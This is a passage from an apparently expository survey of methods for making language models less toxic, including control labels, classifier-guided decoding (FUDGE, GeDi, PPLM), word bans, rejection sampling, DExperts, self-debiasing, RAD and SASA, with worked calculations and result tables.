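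INST also did slightly better than MEDA, which reached 0.16 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Prabhumoye and colleagues credit the instructions, but INST labelled 90% of the clean samples and MEDA only 50%. When they raised MEDA's share to 90% in a small model, it reached 0.14 and INST 0.15, so the number of labelled samples seems to matter more than the wording. They also tried a version of MEDA that used the exact Perspective score, such as 0.01 or 0.67, instead of the two fixed values. It reduced toxicity probability by only 7%, against 36% for ordinary MEDA in the same comparison, probably because the model had to learn dozens of rare labels instead of two common ones.

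The labels had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 54.4% to 53.7% in the 1.3-billion-parameter INST model and rose slightly in the 8.3-billion-parameter one. The researchers report a 0.85% increase in perplexity for the smallest model.

They had also expected labels to preserve the ability to recognise abuse, which filtering might damage. In the smaller models, average scores on four detection tasks were mostly between 50 and 57. Guessing would score 50, so these results are inconclusive. In the 8.3-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 54.7 to 61.7 with INST and to 61.0 with filtering. This is some evidence that filtering doesn't leave a model unable to recognise abuse, at least if the filter is mild and clean text replaces what it removes. When the researchers removed toxic documents without replacing them, a small model's score fell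 by 8%.

### One label per sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled nearly every training sentence "good" or "bad", a method they call conditional training. They trained models the size of the small GPT-2 on 3.3 billion tokens of mixed text and scored the sentences with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. Their threshold of 0.00056 is extremely strict for a probability of toxicity, so many harmless sentences were presumably labelled "bad", and the two labels would have been much more evenly balanced than ATCON's tags. Labels worked substantially better on sentences than on whole documents, as the entropy argument would predict.

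Without a prompt, the average toxicity score of the output was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. These are averages over single outputs, so they can't be compared with a toxicity probability over 25 outputs. Detoxify both labelled the training data and scored the output, which favours conditional training if the model learned the classifier's mistakes.

Of the five methods that Korbak and colleagues compared, conditional training best combined low toxicity with general ability. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the ordinary model averaged 72.1, the conditional model 71.4 and the model trained on filtered data 71.0. The conditional model's text was somewhat less varied.

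The timing of the labels also mattered. Korbak and colleagues took models partway through ordinary training and added labels for the last half or the last tenth of the data. Neither version became as clean as the model with labels throughout, and the last-tenth version fell further short. ATCON's disappointing result fits this pattern. Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 had control tokens in a fraction of its training data, with good results for toxicity according to Korbak and colleagues.

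### A label is one signal among many

During generation, the model treats a label as ordinary text, combining it with the rest of the context to predict the next token. The label may be the only evidence about the tone of what follows when there is no prompt, but a paragraph-long prompt provides much more. This probably explains why CTRL's Wikipedia label made a large difference without a prompt and little difference with one.

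Training text labeled "good" rarely contains insults, so the model is trained on almost no examples of that label followed by one. If a user creates that combination, nothing in the training ensures that the label will have more influence than the insult. Korbak and colleagues tested this by placing the "good" label before prompts that another model had written to provoke abuse. The output was much less toxic than an ordinary model's, but some toxicity remained.

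Their models also learn to predict the labels, since these are ordinary tokens. After a hostile sentence, such a model may well produce the "bad" label and continue with text that matches it. The researchers prevented this by setting that label's probability to zero during generation.

Labels can also be misused. Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that the toxic label makes a model produce toxic text, so a developer who lets users write the beginning of the context lets them choose the label.

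### From a classifier's score to a new probability

A classifier can steer a model without labels or any further training. The calculation starts from Bayes' rule. Let x be the text so far, v a possible next token, and a the attribute "the finished text is non-toxic". The language model supplies P(v | x), the ordinary probability of v. The probability needed is P(v | x, a), how likely v is given that the text turns out non-toxic:

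P(v | x, a) = P(v | x) × P(a | x, v) / P(a | x)

The term P(a | x, v) is the chance that the text turns out non-toxic if v comes next, and a classifier can estimate it. The denominator doesn't depend on v, so the program can ignore it, multiply the other two terms for each token, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Most versions also raise the classifier's score to a power w, which sets the strength of the steering:

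P(v | x, a) is proportional to P(v | x) × P(a | x, v)^w

Suppose the context is "My neighbour is a" and there are only two possible tokens. The hostile word "jerk" has a base probability of 0.6 and the neutral word "teacher" has 0.4. The classifier gives them non-toxic scores of 0.1 and 0.9. With w = 1:

- jerk: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- teacher: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The sum, 0.42, is the denominator P(a | x), the chance that the unsteered text would be non-toxic. Dividing by it gives "jerk" a probability of about 0.14 and "teacher" about 0.86.

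With w = 0, the probabilities do not change. The probability of "jerk" falls to 0.33 with w = 0.5 and to about 0.02 with w = 2. The program adds w times the logarithm of each word's score to that word's logit. At w = 1, this lowers the logit of "jerk" by 2.2 relative to that of "teacher".

Only w = 1 follows from Bayes' rule. A higher value removes more hostile words, but it also magnifies small differences between the scores of harmless ones. If two equally likely, harmless words have scores of 0.95 and 0.80, their probabilities are 54% and 46% at w = 1, but 85% and 15% at w = 10. At the higher value, the classifier largely determines which harmless word appears, which can make the text repetitive or odd without making it less toxic.

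### How FUDGE and GeDi compute the score

An ordinary classifier is poorly suited here because it was trained on complete comments but has to classify unfinished ones. It would also have to score each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 candidates for the next token separately.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, address the first problem by training the classifier on the beginnings of texts. They cut each labeled text off after every token and give each piece the label of the whole text. If the comment "You are the worst driver alive" is labeled toxic, so is "You are the". Many friendly comments begin with the same three words, so the classifier learns roughly how often they lead to a toxic comment.

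Some phrases are harmless in themselves but likely to end badly. Gehman and colleagues found that openings such as "full of" were among the prompts that led every model they tested to produce highly toxic text. A classifier trained on complete comments might not flag "full of", but one trained on beginnings can lower the phrase's probability before the insult appears. Yang and Klein use a small classifier to score only the 200 most likely tokens. They keep the classifier's weight, w, at 1 because any other value would depart from Bayes' rule.

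GeDi takes a different approach to the second problem. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, use a small language model with control codes, like CTRL, as the classifier. It reads the text once with the non-toxic code and once with the toxic code. Each reading gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so two readings are enough to score all the candidates. If the two codes are equally common, the score is

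P(a | x, v) = P(x, v | non-toxic) / (P(x, v | non-toxic) + P(x, v | toxic))

Suppose the text so far is equally probable under both codes, and the small model gives "jerk" a probability of 0.001 after the non-toxic code and 0.009 after the toxic one. The score for "jerk" is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.009) = 0.1, the value in the example above.

Comparing the two codes also cancels out whatever they have in common. Krause and colleagues trained one small model on positive and negative film reviews. It tended to turn any prompt into a film review when it generated text itself, but this mostly stopped when it only supplied scores for a larger GPT-2, because a word like "cinematic" is likely under both codes and gets a score near 0.5. DExperts, a method from 2021, contrasts two models in a similar way.

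GeDi departs from the formula in several ways. Krause and colleagues divide the log probabilities by the number of tokens so far, which makes the scores more stable but shrinks the effect of each new token. This may be one reason they need a w above 1. They also set the probability of some low-scoring tokens to zero, so GeDi is partly a hard constraint.

### How PPLM changes the model's activations

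PPLM is older than both and does not score the candidates at all. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, change the activations from which the model computes its logits. A model stores activations for every token it has read and uses them again for each new one. For each new token, PPLM does the following:

1. The model processes the context as usual.
2. A small classifier estimates from the activations how likely the attribute is.
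3. The program calculates the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each stored activation would change that estimate.
4. It shifts the activations a little in the direction that makes the attribute more likely, and repeats the process up to ten times.
5. The model computes its logits from the shifted activations, and the program draws a token.

*Taming the Beast* (2021) describes each shift that PPLM makes to the activations as the sum of two gradients. One raises the probability of the attribute, and the other keeps the text probable under the original model. Without the second, the shifts could soon produce nonsense. The gradients correspond to the two factors multiplied in Bayes' rule, so PPLM works toward much the same goal in small steps.

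The language model's parameters don't change. The classifier can be a single layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model, because it takes as input activations the language model has already computed. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) points out that a user can swap in a new classifier or combine several without retraining the language model.

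The small classifier can also be a weakness. Yang and Klein tested PPLM on writing the second line of a rhyming couplet in a fixed metre, and it failed on all 154 attempts. Its classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, perhaps because the activations they use as input contain little information about how words sound. FUDGE, whose classifiers use the text itself, succeeded in 44% of the attempts. Toxicity is presumably easier to detect from activations than metre or rhyme.

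### Speed, fluency and toxicity

The repeated gradient steps make PPLM very slow. Gehman and colleagues needed 14 seconds to generate each continuation of up to 20 tokens with PPLM, compared with 0.2 seconds with plain GPT-2. Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for the largest GPT-2 alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. FUDGE generated 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

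Yang and Klein's test of topic control gives the clearest figures on fluency. They had the medium-sized GPT-2 write about subjects such as space or politics. "Topic words" is the average number of different words from a hidden list that appeared in a text. Human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5. FUDGE's fluency score is a range because the raters compared it with each of the other methods separately.

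| Method | Topic words | Perplexity | Fluency, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no steering | 0.22 | 37.1 | 4.11 |
| Fixed bonus for topic words | 0.14 | 33.8 | 2.50 |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 43.1 | 4.05 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 40.7 | 4.16 to 4.30 |

The fixed bonus had the best perplexity and by far the worst fluency, because it made the model repeat the same few words, and repetition is easy to predict. Low perplexity after steering is therefore weak evidence that the text reads well. Raters noticed little or no loss of fluency with PPLM and FUDGE. Quality fell more for the couplets, where FUDGE raised perplexity from 44.3 to 70.9, so the loss probably depends on how far the attribute is from what the model would otherwise have written.

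Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topic control and the formality of translations, but not on toxicity. Krause and colleagues did test GeDi on toxicity, and report that it made the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 significantly less toxic without loss of linguistic quality.

For PPLM, Gehman and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, against 0.48 for plain GPT-2 and 0.23 for GPT-2 after further training on clean text (DAPT). PPLM has the lowest figure, but it was so slow that they drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. With 25 draws, its figure could have been between 0.17 and about 0.37. The upper value applies if all prompts have the same chance of a toxic continuation (1 − 0.83^2.5). PPLM was better than plain GPT-2, but the test does not show that it was better than DAPT, which needs no extra computation after training. PPLM also drew each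 token from only the ten most likely ones, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Labels and classifiers as later baselines

These measurements of PPLM, FUDGE and GeDi date from 2020 and 2021 and apply to GPT-2, so they don't show how well the methods would steer a current model. Labels have been tested more recently. For example, Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested tags for harmful passages in 2026.

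In 2025, Li and colleagues compared activation steering with three baselines in models trained partly on 4chan posts: MEDA, INST and a plain written instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content. According to their description, their version of MEDA puts the exact Perspective score before each training text and begins the prompt at generation with "toxicity: 0". Prabhumoye and colleagues used two fixed values in the original MEDA and found that exact scores worked much less well. If the description is accurate, Li and colleagues compared activation steering with a weaker form of MEDA.

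## Banning words and rejecting outputs

Labels and classifiers make toxic words less likely, but some still get through. Hard constraints rule text out altogether. The program can block every token on a list, or it can discard a whole continuation that a classifier scores as toxic and draw another. Banning words needs almost no computation but doesn't account for what a word means in its sentence. Rejecting whole outputs does, but it takes more computation because the program generates text that it then discards.

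### Setting a word's probability to zero

To ban a token, the program sets its logit to minus infinity. Softmax then gives the token a probability of 0 and raises the other probabilities in proportion.

Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 such a filter, based on a public list of profanity and slurs. They converted each listed word into its sequence of tokens and blocked whichever token would complete the sequence. If the tokens for "idiot" were "id" and "iot", for example, the model could still generate "id" but not "iot" right after it. Toxicity probability fell only from 0.48 to 0.43 on non-toxic prompts, and from 0.33 to 0.27 without a prompt. If every non-toxic prompt carries the same risk, the first drop means that the share of single continuations that were toxic fell from about 2.6% to 2.2%, which leaves roughly six in seven of the toxic continuations.

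Banning a word also damages the text most where the model gives that word a high probability. Suppose a hostile context gives "idiot" a probability of 99%. Banning it leaves 1% for all the other tokens, so the program has to multiply their probabilities by 100, and a token that had 0.05% now has 5%. Such tokens are usually poor continuations, so the sentence may read oddly.

A soft ban avoids this, but the model can still write the banned word. *Antislop* (2025), a paper on suppressing a model's overused words, multiplies the probability of a listed word by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban. In its example, the model has written "The art of", and "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 while the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times the probability of "Mural". The sampling rule drops every token with less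 than a tenth of the top token's probability, so the model still writes "Tapestry". This is reasonable for a cliché, but a developer most needs a ban on insults to hold in contexts where the model has no likely alternative.

Bans also work in beam search, a combination known as safe beam search. The program keeps several partial continuations at once, say the five most probable. It extends each with every possible token, keeps the five most probable results and repeats. A continuation with a banned token has a probability of zero and drops out. Because the program follows other continuations in parallel, it can abandon a sentence that was heading for a banned word, whereas ordinary sampling has to finish that sentence another way.

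### Where the list comes from

People can compile a list by hand, or a program can mine one from examples of bad text. An algorithm called Fightin' Words, for example, looks for words that distinguish two collections. It compares a word's odds in the bad examples with its odds in the good ones, and divides the logarithm of the ratio by its standard error. Suppose "steal" occurs 60 times in 10,000 words of bad examples and 10 times in 10,000 words of good ones. The odds ratio is about 6, and its logarithm, 1.8, is about five times the standard error. A word with counts of 6 and 1 has the same ratio, but with so little evidence the logarithm is less than twice the standard error, so the word ranks much lower. (The full algorithm also smooths the counts.)

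Mining text can find words that indicate toxicity but appear on no profanity list, such as "steal". However, banning "steal" also blocks sentences that condemn theft.

### How words get past the list

Word filters tend to assume that a model produces each word in one step, as *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023) points out, but models generate tokens, and a word often takes several. Different token sequences can also spell the same word, as *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) mentions, so a filter that blocks "id" followed by "iot" does not block "idi" followed by "ot". Capitalized, plural and derived forms also need their own entries in the list.

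A broader ban also removes harmless words. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of language models playing the word-guessing game Taboo, one method bans every token that begins with the stem of a forbidden word and every token that forms the beginning of a forbidden word. If the forbidden word is "idiot", this also blocks "idiots" and "idiotic". If it is "ass", the method would block "assist", "assume" and even "as". The study's other method lets the model write freely until it completes a forbidden word. The program then returns to the first token of that word, blocks that token at that position only, and lets the model continue. Returning to the first token keeps the model from getting stuck halfway through a word it isn't allowed to finish.

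*Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) blocks only tokens that start a word, because blocking tokens mid-word produces repeated fragments or invalid characters. Its test for the start of a word can miss words attached to punctuation, so an insult directly after an opening quotation mark might get through. This would be a serious gap for toxicity, because Gehman and colleagues found that some of the innocuous prompts that led every model to highly toxic text contained opening quotation marks.

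Alternative spellings also get past the list of banned words. Models produce them even without a filter, since people use them on the web. Gehman and colleagues quote a GPT-3 continuation containing "a$$hole" and a CTRL continuation containing "p—y". Perspective scored the GPT-3 text 0.62, which counts as toxic, but the CTRL text only 0.45.

A longer list could include these spellings, but it can't stop an insult made of ordinary words. In both Taboo studies, models turned to synonyms and paraphrase when their first choice was unavailable. In a hostile sentence, the most likely synonyms of a banned insult are other insults. If the list covers those too, the model can still write "The driver told him his own mother must be ashamed of him," and no reasonable list would block "mother" or "ashamed." Gehman and colleagues also note that toxicity classifiers rely heavily on swearwords, so a classifier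 may miss some of these insults as well, and measurements probably overstate how well a word filter works.

### Search under logical constraints

A blocklist can only forbid words. Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, developed a form of beam search for rules that combine required and forbidden phrases with "and", "or" and "not". The user writes the rule as a set of clauses that must all hold, where each clause lists one or more alternatives. For example, a clause could allow the old name for a dashboard warning lamp while banning the insult:

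(not "idiot") or "idiot light"

The program tracks the state of each clause for every partial text. This clause holds provisionally at the start, because the model may still write "idiot". If it does, the clause fails for the moment, but adding "light" can still satisfy it. Once the text contains "idiot light", the clause holds permanently, so it would no longer prevent the model from calling somebody an idiot in the next sentence. A plain ban such as (not "moron") also holds provisionally at the start, but once violated, it fails permanently.

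At each step, the program discards texts that have irreparably violated a clause or that rank too low in probability or in the number of clauses they satisfy. It groups the remaining texts by which clauses they have permanently satisfied, and fills the beam with the best text from each group in turn. Without the groups, texts that satisfied the easy clauses early would crowd out the rest. The program also gives a small bonus to texts that have begun a required phrase. The number of calls to the language model grows no faster than in ordinary beam search, however many clauses there are.

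Lu and colleagues tested the method on recipes, with a GPT-2 model that had to mention every given ingredient and no others. Ordinary beam search produced extra ingredients amounting to 14.3% of the number given, and NeuroLogic reduced this to 0.6%. The share of given ingredients in the text rose from 86.5% to 95.8%, and the recipes became slightly more similar to human ones. They did not test toxicity. A plain blocklist would gain little from the method, because a text never satisfies a ban permanently when the next word could still break it. All candidate texts therefore fall into one group, and the method becomes almost the same as beam search with banned words. It is more useful when a reply must include certain facts and also avoid certain words.

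### Drawing again

Rejection lets the model finish before anything judges the text. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind used the following procedure:

1. The model generates a continuation.
2. A classifier scores it, and the program returns it if the score is below 0.01.
3. Otherwise the model tries again, up to four times in all.
4. If all four score 0.01 or more, the program returns the one with the lowest score.

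The classifier was a version of BERT, a language model for analysing text, which the researchers trained on online comments and readers' judgements of them. They evaluated the outputs with Perspective, so that the same classifier did not both choose and grade them. The output filter reduced the toxicity probability of the 1.4-billion-parameter C4 model from 0.44 to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.16 to 0.01 without a prompt, but the probability was still 0.31 on toxic prompts. With the strictest training-data filter, it had been 0.17 on non-toxic prompts. Human raters found the filtered outputs about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the unfiltered ones.

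Suppose the classifier is perfect and the four draws are independent, each with probability p of being toxic. The program then returns a toxic text only if all four are toxic, which has probability p^4. For p = 0.08, this is about 0.00004, or one output in 24,000. For p = 0.5, it is about 0.06, or one in 16.

The measured results are much worse than this. If all prompts carry the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.44 means that about 2.3% of single continuations are toxic. The fourth power of 2.3% is less than one in three million, but the measured toxicity probability of 0.05 corresponds to about one in 500 continuations.

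One reason is that prompts differ in how often they lead to toxic text. The draws are independent only for a given prompt, and a prompt that produces one toxic continuation will often produce four. Suppose nine prompts in ten never lead to toxic text and the tenth does so 80% of the time. The average probability p of a toxic continuation is still 0.08, but the average probability that all four are toxic is 0.1 × 0.8^4, or about 0.04. That is about a thousand times what it would be if every prompt had the same p.

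The classifier also makes mistakes, and more draws do not correct them. Suppose it passes 10% of toxic texts and all harmless ones. With p = 0.08, each draw has a 0.8% chance of being toxic and passing, and a 92% chance of being harmless and passing. About 0.9% of the returned texts are then toxic, however many draws the program allows. A threshold as low as 0.01 should catch more toxic texts, but it also rejects more harmless ones, so it requires more draws. Some of the returned texts counted as toxic may be harmless, since Perspective can give a high score to a text that BERT was right to pass.

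The test used continuations of at most 20 tokens. If each 20-token stretch had an independent 8% chance of being toxic, a 200-token reply would have a 57% chance of containing at least one toxic stretch, and all four drafts would contain one about 10% of the time. In practice the stretches are not independent, because an insult early in a reply makes later ones more likely, but rejecting whole outputs still gets harder as they get longer.

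### How a small rise in loss can hide a biased filter

Developers often judge the side effects of a remedy by the rise in loss on ordinary text. Welbl and colleagues show that for rejection this measure can miss almost anything. Their proof concerns a simpler procedure than the one with four draws. The program always accepts a text that the classifier approves, and accepts a flagged text with a small probability ε, so that it cannot go on drawing forever. If the model gives a text x the probability P(x), and the program accepts x with probability c(x), the filtered system produces x with probability

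P(x) × c(x) / Z

Z is the average acceptance rate over everything the model might write. It is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers the result, and c(x) is at least ε. The filtered probability is therefore at least ε × P(x). Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives the bound:

rise in loss per token ≤ −(1/n) × ln ε

With ε = 10^−8 and a document of 500 tokens, the rise is at most 18.4 / 500, or about 0.04. That is close to the 0.03 that the mildest training filter added on the cleanest documents.

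Welbl and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags every text mentioning female actors. The filtered system would accept only one in 100 million such drafts, so it would almost never write about them. Yet the loss on a 500-token article about an actress would rise by no more than 0.04 per token, because the filter lowers the document's probability once and the loss spreads that reduction over all 500 tokens.

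The researchers also estimated the rise in loss for a filter that picks the best of four drafts. On Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and four ethnic groups, the rise was at most 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the group. These small, similar figures do not show that the filter treats the groups alike, though a large gap would have been evidence of bias. The same caution applies to filtering training data, because a new model that learned perfectly from the texts a rejection filter let through would have the same small rise in loss and the same bias.

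### Screening in deployed systems

After rejecting an output, a commercial service can sample another, as DeepMind's procedure does, or show the user a fixed message. It also has to decide when to screen, because chatbots usually display words as the model produces them, and a filter on whole outputs would delay the display until the output was complete. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service ran classifiers on both prompts and outputs and blocked those above a set severity. The same year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a classifier that can stop an answer partway, though it targeted information about weapons rather than rudeness.

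*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (ICML 2026) filters out tokens while the answer is being generated, using an estimate of how likely the finished answer is to be safe. This is meant to avoid changing answers that would have been safe anyway, which earlier methods often did and which could make the answers less helpful or less fluent.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* combines such estimates with beam search in a method called InferenceGuard. The paper reports safe-response rates of 94.46% for Alpaca-7B and 98.45% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with about the same computation as ordinary beam search. These rates measure safety in general, not toxicity alone. The "almost surely" in the title refers to a mathematical guarantee that depends on a given cost model, a program that scores how unsafe a response is. The guarantee doesn't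 cover responses that the cost model scores incorrectly.

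## Reweighting the next word with reference models and scores

A soft constraint, unlike a ban, can change a word's logit by an amount that depends on the context. FUDGE and GeDi compute that amount from a classifier using Bayes' rule. Later methods use the difference between two small language models, the generating model's own output under another instruction, a reward score, or a forecast of the rest of the text.

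### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steer a base model with two other language models. They trained an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. All three models read the same context, and each produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The program then combines them:

new logit = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the base model's logit for a token, z⁺ the expert's, z⁻ the anti-expert's, and α the strength of the steering. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose only two tokens can follow, with these logits (the numbers are invented):

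| Token | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert minus anti-expert | New logit, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| his | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 3 |

The base model gives "her" a probability of 73%. The new logits of 0 and 3 lower it to about 5% and raise "his" to 95%. With α = 1, the new logits would be 1 and 2, and "her" would still have 27%. Neither word is offensive, so a word list would block neither. The anti-expert gives "her" the higher probability because that word more often comes next in abusive text, and this difference is enough to steer the sentence away from violence.

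The same rule in terms of probabilities is

new probability is proportional to P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

It has the form of the Bayes calculation, with a ratio in place of the classifier's score. The style of online comments, which the two small models share, cancels out, just as whatever GeDi's two codes have in common does.

The program applies nucleus sampling to the base model's probabilities before it adds the adjustment, so the two small models can reweight the base model's most likely words but cannot add others. This protects fluency, but the method can do little to reduce toxicity when all of those words are hostile.

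### Results on non-toxic prompts

The training comments came from a public collection with human toxicity labels. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators labelled it toxic, and as non-toxic if none did, which gave about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. They steered GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) using experts and anti-experts of three sizes and α = 2. They tested it on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table reports the perplexity of the output under a larger GPT-2.

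| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| Non-toxic expert by itself | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| Further training on clean text (DAPT) | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 |
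| DExperts, small (124 million parameters) | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large (774 million parameters) | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

If every prompt carries the same risk, the large version reduced the share of toxic single continuations from about 2.9% to 0.55%. PPLM had almost no effect when it used the same settings as the other methods, nucleus sampling and 25 continuations per prompt. Gehman and colleagues used different settings, which probably explain much of PPLM's success in their earlier test.

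The expert by itself was hardly less toxic than GPT-2, so most of the benefit comes from contrasting it with the anti-expert. In the "anti-expert only" version, the base model takes the expert's place, so the contrast is between ordinary web text and abusive comments. These also differ in ways unrelated to toxicity, and subtracting those differences pushes the output in irrelevant directions, which would explain the perplexity of 52. Liu and colleagues also attribute the loss of quality to a less effective contrast.

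Human raters compared pairs of continuations for 120 of the prompts. They rated DExperts as fluent as plain GPT-2, and judged it the less toxic of the two 10% more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic. That gap looks small beside the automatic scores, presumably because the raters saw single continuations drawn at random. Most of those are harmless with or without steering, so many pairs probably didn't differ in toxicity.

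DExperts needs very little toxic text. It matched GeDi's toxicity after three minutes of training on about 650 comments, using one graphics processor. It can also steer a model whose parameters are secret. Liu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and the toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. They acknowledge the risk that reversing the sign of α would make a model more toxic just as easily.

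The DExperts toxicity experiment did not include toxic prompts, but a second experiment on sentiment gives some idea of how the method handles an unfavourable context. With models trained on film reviews and α = 3.2, DExperts raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 94% on neutral prompts, but reached only 36% on prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively all 25 times. On those same prompts, GeDi reached 27%, DAPT 14%, and the version of DExperts with only an anti-expert 4%. Steering towards negative sentiment was easier, with 64% of continuations negative after prompts that had almost always led to positive ones.

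### The model as its own bad example

Training an anti-expert may be unnecessary, because a base model already knows how abusive text sounds. Schick, Udupa and Schütze introduced self-debiasing in 2021 on this principle. The model reads the context twice, once as it stands and once after a sentence announcing that the text contains rude or hateful language. Any token that becomes more likely after the announcement is suspect. If its probability is p in the ordinary reading and p′ in the other, the program multiplies p by

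exp(−λ × (p′ − p))

and leaves all other tokens alone before rescaling. In the earlier example of the driver, the model gave "liar" 67%, "idiot" 24% and "cab" 9%. Suppose the announcement raises "idiot" to 44%. With λ = 10 the program multiplies its probability by exp(−2), or 0.135, and after rescaling "idiot" has about 4%. With λ = 50 it practically disappears.

The rule uses the difference between the two probabilities, whereas DExperts uses their ratio, so the rule hardly affects rare words. An insult whose probability rises from 0.1% to 1% has become ten times as likely, but at λ = 10 it loses less than a tenth of its probability. Such a word could appear at many positions in a long text. Raising λ suppresses more of these words but also magnifies every small, accidental difference between the two readings.

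DetoxiGen combines this idea with training. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, replace the written announcement with 100 "virtual tokens", which are lists of numbers that the model reads as if they were words. They adjusted these numbers until the model, with its own parameters frozen, produced toxic comments like those in the collection that Liu and colleagues had used. The training needed no non-toxic examples, and the result takes up very little memory. At each step the program computes

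new probability = P + α × (P − P_toxic)

It clips results to the range 0 to 1 and rescales them. Niu and colleagues chose α = 5 as the best balance between toxicity and fluency. At that strength, the formula gives 0 or less whenever P_toxic is at least 1.2 times P, so a token becomes impossible if the virtual tokens make it just 20% more likely. The reweighting therefore acts as a hard constraint on many tokens, though the set of forbidden tokens changes with the context.

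On non-toxic prompts, DetoxiGen gave GPT-2 Large a toxicity probability of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.54. Llama-2 7B scored 0.103 and 26.55. Niu and colleagues compare the GPT-2 result with 0.128 for DExperts and 0.520 for untreated GPT-2, but all their comparison figures exactly match those in the 2021 DExperts paper. The Perspective toxicity scorer has changed since then, and in 2024 another group measured only 0.191 for untreated GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts. If Niu and colleagues scored their own output with a later version of Perspective, DetoxiGen's effect could be closer to a reduction from 0.19 to 0.115, and it may not be better than DExperts.

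### RAD and SASA

Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which Deng and Raffel published in 2023, uses a separate reward model to score text for the desired attribute. RAD appends each likely next token to the text so far, scores the result with the reward model, and adds β times the score to the token's logit. The reward model reads from left to right, so it can store its calculations for the existing text and process only the new token each time. This avoids most of the computation needed to run a classifier on every candidate.

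β is typically between 10 and 500, because two candidates that differ by one word usually get similar scores. If the scores are 0.92 and 0.90, a β of 100 changes the difference between their logits by 2, which multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 7.

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, obtain the score without a second model. Their method, SASA, relies on the list of numbers with which the language model represents the text so far. For each of two million labelled comments, they recorded this list at the last token. The points for toxic and non-toxic comments form two overlapping clouds, and a formula from classical statistics gives the best flat boundary between them, assuming that both clouds are bell-shaped and have the same spread:

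w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) / 2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

The representations of non-toxic and toxic comments have centres μ₁ and μ₂, and Σ describes their shared spread. The boundary passes through b, the midpoint between the centres, and w is perpendicular to the boundary. Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which comments vary a lot. For a new text with representation g, the margin is w · (g − b) divided by the length of w. A positive margin means the text is on the non-toxic side, and a larger positive margin means it is further from the boundary.

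During generation, SASA computes the margin that each plausible next token would produce. It applies softmax to these margins and adds β times each result to the token's logit. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is toxic and the base model's five candidates for the next token are "and" (58%), "which" (31%), "even" (4%), "as" (4%) and "so" (3%). The adjustment raises "even" to 99% and lowers "which" to 1%, almost completely overriding the base model's probabilities. All five words are harmless, so the boundary is responding to where the sentence seems to be going.

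Ko and colleagues prove that this adjustment is optimal in a specific sense. Among all possible probabilities for the next token, it maximises

average score − (1/β) × divergence from the original probabilities

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The proof shows that no other rule could get the same average score while staying closer to the original model. It applies to any score, including a bad one, and to one token at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that the finished sentence is non-toxic or fluent.

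### RAD, SASA and self-debiasing in the same test

Ko and colleagues tested RAD and SASA on GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 7B, and self-debiasing on GPT-2 Large. The next table gives the results for GPT-2 Large on the "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, for which every model in the original study produced toxic text. Many of these prompts contain swearwords or insults.

| Method | Strength | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
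|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.883 | 0.976 | 6.88 |
| Self-debiasing | λ = 10 | 0.380 | 0.394 | 14.27 |
| Self-debiasing | λ = 100 | 0.263 | 0.243 | 23.55 |
| RAD | β = 500 | 0.383 | 0.348 | 10.26 |
| SASA | β = 50 | 0.545 | 0.582 | 11.47 |
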